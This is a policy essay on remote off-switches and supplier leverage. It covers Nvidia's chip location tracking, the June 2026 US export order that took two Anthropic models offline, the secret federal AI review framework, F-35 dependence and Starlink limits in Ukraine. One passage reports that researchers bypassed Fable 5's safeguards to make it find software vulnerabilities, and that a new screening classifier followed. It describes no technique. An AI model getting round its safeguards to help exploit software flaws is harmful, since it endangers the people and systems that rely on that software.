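Pings can't stop Chinese users from getting around the export controls by renting computers in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access that was meant to close this gap. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The department considers chips sent to these countries to have a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion.

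The rule changes the bargain over chip controls for the company in Jakarta. Proponents of verification had argued that it could spare honest countries from new restrictions, and until November Indonesia could reply that it wasn't facing any. Now the company needs permission for its next shipment, so faster approval in return for location checks would help it. The rule lowers W in the inequality from the second section, because unrestricted American chips are no longer an alternative. It may also raise q, the expected chance of coercion, since Washington has just shown how quickly it can change the terms for a whole region.

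Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin he had both reactions. He supported keeping out smugglers but feared "vilifying an entire region", because customers who had already passed background checks now faced more vetting. The company would adopt Nvidia's location software at once if that helped its customers get chips. This is the response one would expect from buyers with few substitutes, although a reseller's interests differ from a government's.

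On 30 November, Nvidia said that it would apply the new remote-access rules worldwide and asked Congress to give them a firmer legal basis. It also said that non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its location software. It did not say when this would start or what would happen to a company that refused. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia did not specify whether American officials would see the data outside formal audits, which may be the most important detail for an Indonesian ministry whose work runs on rented chips.

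### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export it, which stopped sales, but in mid-July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

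On 31 July, about two weeks after the change of policy, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's statement that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. The regulator asked the company to explain the risks and provide documents. Its public statement relied on the unnamed experts and included no technical findings of its own.

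The American debate made it easy for China's regulator to accuse Nvidia. Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months earlier, and Foster had told reporters in May about a plan for chips that would not start without a valid licence. The regulator conflated what Americans wanted to build with what Nvidia had already sold. Proposals for future chips do not prove that the H20 contained any such feature.

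Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door that would let someone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer published a longer reply, also addressed to Washington, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology, and cited Clipper as a policy that had failed for such reasons. He accepted software that customers install and control themselves, such as services for finding lost phones.

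The denial didn't restore Nvidia's sales. In August, Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work. A social-media account linked to the state broadcaster said the chip was not safe, advanced or environmentally friendly. In September, the press reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

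Nvidia then built the kind of software it had said was acceptable. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets the owner of many chips monitor their performance and location. According to press reports at the time, it would estimate location partly from the delay in exchanging messages with Nvidia's servers. Customers would install it by choice, and it was read-only, so it could report on a chip but not change how the chip worked. Nvidia also published the code that runs on customers' machines so that outsiders could check this.

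Joining Nvidia's monitoring programme was optional for less than a year. In early November 2026, Nvidia made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At the end of the month, it extended the requirement to all non-American neoclouds. By Nvidia's count, the software then covered more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. The software's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two latest chip families, according to a report that Voltgrid News cites, so many older chips would be outside the system.

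This is consistent with the 2025 denial, since read-only software is not a kill switch. But it shows that a manufacturer's promise to keep a control voluntary can lapse when its government's priorities change. Nvidia faced intense pressure over smuggling that autumn, and the new condition applied only to foreigners.

### What China buys now

By late 2026, American rules were no longer the only limit on China's imports of Nvidia chips. Washington had decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, February 2026) found that the decision would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but did not seem to have altered China's drive to build its own chips.

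*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a November Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. Beijing had let some through but had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000.

Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defence package, would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Beijing would then be rationing H200s while the US blocked sales of the more advanced chips.

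### Distrust or pretext?

Chinese officials may have feared that Washington could track or disable Nvidia's chips, or they may have used security as a pretext for pushing companies towards Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

Chinese distrust would have been reasonable, because American think tanks had been publishing designs for chip locks since January 2024 and members of Congress were drafting laws about them. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to end up in China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report. The Reuters report came too late to explain the summons, and the trackers were added to the shipments rather than built into the chips. But it showed that American authorities were willing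 to track exported hardware secretly.

The timing suggests that the security complaint was a pretext. Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China since 2024 without a public security dispute of this kind, although a hidden switch would have been just as dangerous then, and the complaint came just as sales were about to resume. The remarks about performance and the environment also suggest that someone was collecting reasons not to buy. If Beijing had believed that Washington could turn off Nvidia chips at will, it should have worried more about the hundreds of thousands already in Chinese data centres than about new orders, and there is no sign of a general order to remove them.

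The import figures fit either explanation. A government protecting its chip industry would ration foreign chips so that its leading AI companies could compete while everyone else bought Chinese chips. A government afraid of a shutdown might do the same, because losing 10,000 foreign chips at each of several companies would do limited damage. It would be accepting an off-switch in a small part of its computing, as the second section suggested a cautious country might.

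The two motives also reinforce each other. Even without believing in hidden circuits, China had good reason to fear a cut-off, because Washington had blocked H20 sales in April and allowed them again in July by changing a licensing decision. Lutnick had then described dependence on American chips as the goal. Subsidies for Huawei are both industrial policy and protection against the next such decision. "Pretext" describes the specific charge against the H20 better than it describes China's wider wish to stop relying on American chips.

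Some evidence could separate the explanations:

- **An examination of the chips.** If Chinese laboratories inspected the H20 or H200 and found no remote controls, a government worried about hidden switches should relax. One that wanted to protect Huawei would find another objection.
- **The pattern of restrictions.** Distrust would lead to strict bans in the army, banks and power grids, and more freedom for companies training chatbots. Protection would be strictest wherever a Chinese chip was good enough, however harmless the use.
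- **Imports from elsewhere.** If a company outside American control offered an equally good chip, a government that feared Washington would welcome it, whereas one promoting domestic chips would discourage that too.
- **Changes over time.** Restrictions that tightened whenever Huawei's output rose would point to industrial policy. Restrictions that followed American laws on tracking would point to distrust.

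The reported emphasis on government work suggests that Beijing distrusts the chips, but the limits on ordinary internet companies point to protectionism. Beijing probably had a real worry and raised it when it was commercially useful. Its import policy since then looks more like protectionism, mainly because the policy has continued with a different chip, without any published finding against that chip. This judgement is tentative because the Chinese government doesn't publish its reasons for individual import decisions.

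If the whole package in the defence bill passes, Congress will require location checks and ban the best chips in the same law. Either measure could then have caused a fall in Chinese purchases, so the bill would not be a good test of whether tracking laws change what China buys.

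## The June 2026 order that shut off two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the United States used an export control to take two AI models offline around the world within hours. Anthropic, their developer, ran both as online services and could withdraw them itself. One stayed offline for about 18 days. By contrast, there is no public record of a government remotely disabling an AI chip that it had allowed a company to export.

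### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such uses. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems.

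Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon took its concerns to the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two conflicting accounts of how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it, and that the company refused. He said the bypass could have given someone a working cyber weapon, and that the administration turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

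Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which turned up a few minor, known flaws. It argued that withdrawing a model over such a finding would stop almost all new releases if the government treated every developer alike.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to have a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that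 evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans

American export law usually works through published lists of controlled products. But the Commerce Department can privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

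Lutnick's letter covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law can treat this as an export to India. Only U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, so the company could probably have blocked most connections from abroad, but the address doesn't show whether someone in Chicago is Canadian or American. Many people also use a model through their employer's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the rule could reach internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model. If an insurer in Ohio sends 500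 employees' requests through one account, Anthropic sees only the insurer's account and can't tell whether any of the employees are foreign.

Even a very good check would have been risky. If ten million foreign nationals had tried to use Fable, a check that caught 99.9 per cent of them would still have let in 10,000, and each case could have counted as an illegal export.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone, and chose export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. An official had told Axios that Fable should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer defences. That fits Transformer's argument, since an American criminal could attack those computers as easily as a foreign one. If so, the government used a rule about foreigners to block a domestic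 product, and users abroad lost access because the most convenient law was an export law.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The department's power to do this is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to apply export controls to a model or to access to one. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

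The legal argument depends on the meaning of "release". A deemed export happens when somebody releases technology to a foreigner, but a Fable user sends a request and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The government might reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers.

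Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code before running it. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The same reasoning would exempt a chatbot's answers.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore itself be a controlled export. But Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and applied it to all foreigners.

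Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, when Fable had been offline for 11 days. The government withdrew the controls a week later. The harm came before a court could rule, so an off-switch with a weak legal basis can be effective if its holder needs it for only a few weeks.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which restored Mythos to organisations on an attached list but left Fable unavailable. According to Anthropic, the listed organisations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

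On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos didn't widen immediately, even though it no longer required a licence. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about extending access to more American and foreign partners.

Anthropic had meanwhile tested how dangerous the bypass was. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Fable had also written code to demonstrate one of the flaws, and every model in the comparison could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the result is right, foreigners could have got the ability that the order denied them by downloading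 Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers everywhere got back a slightly more restrictive product.

The company also made several promises to the government:

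- early access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's own engineers helping the government's testers;
- quick notice of serious ways around the safeguards, and a view of its reports on attackers before publication;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

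These promises all concern safety or security, so obtaining them was not coercive use. Anthropic says they partly reflect work it was already doing with the government. But other developers will have noticed that Anthropic made them while its newest product was off the market.

One of Anthropic's proposals could help foreign customers. Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it wants to score each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The technique Amazon reported would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same. A government that tied its off-switch to such a score could shut off models in far fewer cases than one that relied on an official's judgement, but nobody has yet agreed to do that.

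### The reaction at the G7 and in Brussels

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. On his way there, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong to accept the situation and fail to diversify, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). He treated the order as a reason to reduce Canada's dependence, even though it had revealed no hostility towards the country.

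Newsday reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they cut off access like a light switch. His warning resembles the second section's argument that using an off-switch puts the holder's future sales at risk. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) adds that he led talks with leaders and technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, about supplying advanced models to "trusted partners".

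India is not a member of the G7, but Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended. According to Silicon Canals, he said that democracies needed unfettered access to the best models to protect their critical infrastructure. The models could help defend computer systems as well as attack them, so a country that lost access to them might become less safe. CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, similarly argued in July that the shutdown had hurt network defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground.

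In Brussels, the order strengthened an existing campaign for technological independence. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that Europe had to be able to act on its own terms. Inside Telecom's *Washington Anthropic Models Ban Shatters G7 Trust* also cites Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, who thought the shutdown showed that technological sovereignty had never been an abstract idea. In Paris, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* called the suspension the moment the kill switch became real.

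European governments disagreed, however, about how far to go in response and how much to spend (Euronews, 2026). In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the AI supply chain, after France dropped its objections. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, an article for CEPA, that the EU's negotiator had asked above all for guaranteed access to American chips and models but did not get a guarantee. Like the earlier buyers of Cray computers and users of GPS, the Europeans deepened their relationship with a supplier they distrusted.

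The order probably did not cause France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, to drop the American software company Palantir for a French supplier, ChapsVision. *Trump's AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit* treats that decision as a key sign of the move away from American AI, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a new data system in the few days between the order and the summit. The decision fits better with the older French wish for independence.

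### Models that nobody can switch off

Competitors quickly advertised their products as protection against American export controls. Lawfare reports that Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, said its Fugu Ultra model offered top-level ability without the risk of such controls. Even Palantir, a contractor to the American military, advised customers around the world to use models with downloadable weights so they could control their own fate.

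When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can copy the file and run it on their own computers. The developer can refuse to release the next version but can't recall the copies that people already have. Most of the best-known open models are Chinese, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Reiners considers them comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run. But Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) wrote in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. The difference may not matter for summarising medical records, but it may matter a great deal for finding flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker does.

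The protection applies only to a copy that the user runs or that a trusted local company runs for them. A hospital in Lyon that used Kimi through Moonshot's own servers would exchange an American off-switch for a Chinese one. Running a copy also takes a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hospital would need at least 13 of them just to load the model. Those chips are American, and if future versions have licences, the hospital could lose the machines that run the model even though nobody can switch off the model itself.

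Chinese models also worry European governments, which have spent the past few years passing laws against security risks from Chinese technology. A downloaded model can't send data to Beijing if the hospital keeps it disconnected from the internet, but its training could have given it biases or weaknesses that are hard to find. Reiners still thinks the appeal of Chinese models may prove irresistible.

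No government can withdraw a downloadable model, which reassures the hospital but removes the safety benefit of an off-switch. If someone discovered that such a model helped criminals attack water systems, no one could recall it. Barnett and colleagues had the same concern about rogue systems that spread to personal computers. An export order that leads foreign customers to adopt downloadable models therefore reduces the share of the world's AI that anyone, including the government that gave the order, can stop in an emergency.

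### A clumsy safety measure or a demonstration of power

Reiners thinks European fears of a kill switch are overblown. He says the administration issued the order as a knee-jerk response to a reported security problem, and had only one suitable tool. If Washington wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so with less damage to its own most profitable companies.

Much of the evidence supports him. Washington asked nothing of France, Canada or India in return for restoring access. The order affected American customers as much as foreign ones, and locked out some of the Anthropic employees who might have fixed the problem. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. A government planning to pressure its allies would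 probably have consulted its diplomats.

Some commentators suspected that the administration simply wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. If so, the order would be less defensible as a safety measure, but it still wouldn't be an attempt to coerce foreigners.

The opposing view is that the motive hardly matters, because everyone now knows the power exists. One cabinet secretary could shut off a product worldwide with a letter that gave no reasons, on a legal theory that his own department had previously rejected. Foreign users had no notice. A future secretary might send a similar letter over a trade dispute, knowing that Anthropic had obeyed the last one within hours.

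The letter of 26 June is better evidence for this view than the original order. Under that order, the government couldn't cut off foreigners without also cutting off American companies and hearing their complaints, which restrained it to some extent. Two weeks later it restored Mythos to chosen American organisations while foreign partners waited. A list of approved organisations is much easier to enforce than a rule about nationality, and easier to use for pressure, because officials can add or remove one name at a time. But Mythos had few users, and a similar list for a mass-market product like Fable would be far harder to run.

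Both views can be right, since Reiners is mainly discussing intentions and his opponents are discussing capabilities. The inequality in the second section helps a buyer weigh the two. It included only the risk of coercion, q, and the June order is a reason to add the loss from shutdowns with other causes. In the original illustration, the technology was worth 100 a year, and a state with a mediocre substitute could tolerate an 11.7 per cent chance of coercion. An 18-day shutdown removes about 5 per cent of a year's value, or 5. If disruption tripled that loss to 15, and such a shutdown happened every year, the tolerable chance of coercion would fall to (100 + 5 − 15 − 70) / 300, or 6.7 per cent.

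Clumsy shutdowns alone would therefore not drive such a state away, but they would make it much less tolerant of any hint of coercion. The figure of 15 is also high for June 2026. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and most could go back to Opus 4.8. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would have done far more harm. Foreign governments learned from the episode how easily Washington could act, but very little about how much a cut-off would hurt them.

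Reiners sees some merit in the European reaction. He accuses Washington of wanting its allies' loyalty while keeping the right to use its dominance when convenient, and notes that US controls on the most advanced models have only tightened since the summer. He argues that the fear itself does damage because it could push Europe towards the Chinese models that American policy is supposed to keep out.

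### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, ten days before Lutnick's letter. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a three-step review of new models before their release. First, the National Security Agency tests a model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with anyone else. Finally, the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

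Taking part is voluntary. The order states that its section on new models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing one. Lutnick's letter didn't strictly break that promise, because it relied on export law, but that distinction would do little to reassure a developer deciding whether to cooperate.

OpenAI faced that decision almost immediately. On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

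Two think tanks with different politics concluded that the executive order had created a licensing system in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the scheme voluntary in name only. The evidence is strong that OpenAI delayed its launch because the government asked. It is a reasonable guess that OpenAI also feared an export order, since the order against Anthropic had come two weeks earlier, but how much is unknown.

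The details were due by 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using them. A few days later, the administration showed the framework to staff from large technology companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked in September for the framework to be published. She notes that the preview had largely left out developers of open-source models.

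The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. The second question matters most to a dependent state. If Britain's AI safety testers or France's cyber defence agency can't examine a model until the American review ends, Washington controls their access without switching anything off.

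Delay would be a gentler form of pressure than a shutdown. If the government took its full 30 days and a group of American trusted partners then had the model for another 30, a bank in Frankfurt would get it two months after the review began. The bank would lose no tool it was already using, so the immediate harm would be small, but attackers who had obtained similar abilities elsewhere would have a two-month head start. Officials could also shorten the wait for friendly countries without announcing a sanction against anyone. For this reason, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an Indian policy newsletter, discusses the American system as a question of other countries' access and sovereignty.

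Three people familiar with the framework told Dahlkamp and colleagues that it would exempt models with downloadable weights. That makes some sense while those models are less capable than the best closed ones. If they catch up, however, the government will review closed models, which it could withdraw later, but not equally capable models that nobody can withdraw. The exemption also leaves foreign customers free to choose the substitutes that the June order made attractive.

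The US government could easily remove some of the uncertainty. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical thresholds at which a model becomes a concern, so that developers and customers could anticipate restrictions. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It considers the AI Kill Switch Act an early attempt at such a law, though the bill would give foreign governments no right of appeal.

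## Withheld updates, data and services

A supplier can disable a product from a distance, without having built a switch into it, by withholding supplies or services it needs. Belgium's fighter jets, for example, need American spare parts, software and data, and would gradually become useless if these stopped arriving, though nobody has shown that the United States can turn the jets off. Anthropic, by contrast, could take two models offline within hours in June 2026 because it ran them on servers it controlled.

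### The F-35 and its missing kill switch

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and many of its allies. In early March 2025, after Washington cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers across Europe asked whether it could also disable its allies' F-35s. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* collects the official replies. Belgium's chief of defence said on 5 March that he had no indication that this was possible. Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them in its own defence. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch". Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* repeats that statement.

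The denials are probably true. TWZ and UK Defence Journal both found no evidence of a remote switch in any F-35, but both describe a dependence that the denials do not address.

Spare parts are the simplest example. The manufacturers keep the rights to much of the technical data, and many electronic boxes are sealed, so a foreign air force has to send them to approved workshops for repair. An air force that lost this support could strip some jets for parts to keep others flying, but only for a while. Parts are often scarce even for American squadrons.

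The jets also rely on a computer network called ALIS, which Lockheed Martin is replacing with one called ODIN. The network manages maintenance and orders parts, and crews use it to load each mission's data before take-off, including a library of enemy radars. The jet compares the signals it picks up with this library and works out the route on which it is hardest to detect. If an opponent introduces a new radar and nobody updates the library, the plane can still fly, but its route may take it within range of a missile battery.

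An American unit prepares these libraries, and the countries that use them pay for them, but American policy bars those countries from testing the data independently outside the continental United States. Britain wanted its own laboratory for the work. The defence analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says Washington finally refused in 2009 because it judged that its partners were already committed and would assume that it would always act in good faith. This resembles the hold-up problem in the second section. Israel is the only buyer that negotiated the right to operate outside the network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad.

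The F-35 programme office responded to such worries by citing "well-established agreements" with every operator. Turkey also had agreements, but after it bought Russian air-defence missiles, the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019, with other members' support, and withheld jets Turkey had already paid for. Washington said the missiles endangered the F-35's secrets, which is a security reason and not simply a pretext for pressure. Still, other buyers learned that a contract and payment don't guarantee delivery.

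### What the buyers decided

The Pentagon's denial came after two allies had said they were rethinking their plans for new fighters (Breaking Defense, 2025). SOFX's *Pentagon Rejects F-35 'Kill Switch' Fears as Allies Reassess Purchases* (2025) lists Germany, Portugal and Canada as the worried governments. Wolfgang Ischinger, the former head of the Munich Security Conference, said that Berlin might consider cancelling its contract if Washington restricted German jets as it had Ukraine's F-16s (The Aviationist, *The F-35 'Kill Switch'*, 2025). The Americans had reportedly stopped helping to update the F-16s' radar jammers.

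Most F-35 customers stayed with the jet. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said in March 2025 that he regretted his part in buying it, because the United States might threaten to disable Denmark's weapons to get Greenland. In October, Denmark announced that it would buy 16 more. Belgium and Britain also decided to add to their fleets that year, and Germany kept its order. Switzerland later cut its order because the price had risen. Spain ruled the jet out in August 2025 and chose European aircraft, partly to spend its defence money in Europe.

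Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s and was still debating the purchase in October 2026. That month, *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026) presented Sweden's Gripen as a possible route to independence from Washington. But the latest Gripen has an American engine, as do the first prototypes of the stealth fighter that Turkey is developing, so a country that replaces the F-35 may still need an American export licence.

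The lack of a good substitute explains much of this loyalty. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated that building a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and vast investment. Some governments also had reason to think that Washington would hesitate to withhold support, because the dependence is partly mutual. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, got 42 per cent of its 2023 revenue from the United States and 26 per cent from Britain.

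The worry has outlasted the rumour. In November 2026, *F-35 : un ex-officier de la CIA prévient que le Maroc dépendrait* (Hessoun, 2026) reported a warning from Björn Beam, a former CIA officer, that Morocco would depend on Washington for updates if it bought the jet. Bronk sympathised with such fears, but pointed out that a country whose targeting, long-range communications and munitions are all American has bigger problems than the F-35's data files.

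### Intelligence for Ukraine

Ukraine relied on American military aid, and on American intelligence to find targets in Russian-held territory and to get warning of incoming missiles. On 28 February 2025, President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of cameras in the White House. The United States suspended military aid on 3 March, and two days later the CIA's director confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing.

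American officials were open about the purpose of the pause. The CIA director said Trump had doubted Zelensky's commitment to peace, and Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg compared the pause to hitting a mule on the nose to get its attention. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both aid and intelligence. Kyiv presented the agreement as proof that it had wanted peace all along.

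This was a very clear case of coercion, and it seems to have worked within a week. Washington also gave an effective assurance by restoring the intelligence as soon as it got the concession. The military damage is harder to judge, because Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region lost ground during the pause but were already under heavy pressure.

### Starlink and Starshield

Ukraine also depends heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had also ordered a cut-off during a Ukrainian offensive in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX disputed the report. Reuters had earlier reported that during talks over Ukrainian minerals in February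 2025, American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink. Musk called that false.

SpaceX can use the same control in Ukraine's favour. In early 2026, at Kyiv's request, it blocked terminals that Russian forces were using without permission.

The most serious episode began overnight into 14 October 2026, when drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, started to lose their connection if they flew too fast. Stanciuc (2026), in *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'*, reports that moving terminals dropped out at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour, and that Ukraine's armed forces had no warning. Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at about 400 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor that has to stay below 161 falls behind by about four kilometres every minute. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Starlink velocity caps grounded 2,000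 Bars interceptor drones* (2026) adds Zelensky's claim that the limit had grounded 2,000 jet drones that European governments had paid for.

Nobody accepted responsibility for the restriction. Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limit was a decision for the military and ultimately the president. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters article published in The Straits Times, cited two American officials and a Western one who said that the Pentagon had received a message from the White House to slow the service. A senior American official answered that the president had never made such a request, which left open whether someone else in the White House had. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* later reported that Musk had made the decision.

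On 24 October Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that connections were stable above 400 kilometres an hour again (*Ukraine's Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed*, 2026). The minister credited Zelensky's persistence. But the limit had returned by 12 November, according to Zoria (*The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, 2026). This time SpaceX told Kyiv that there was no restriction, only a technical problem. Zelensky didn't believe it, and two soldiers told Cook that the limit was still in force in mid-November (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026).

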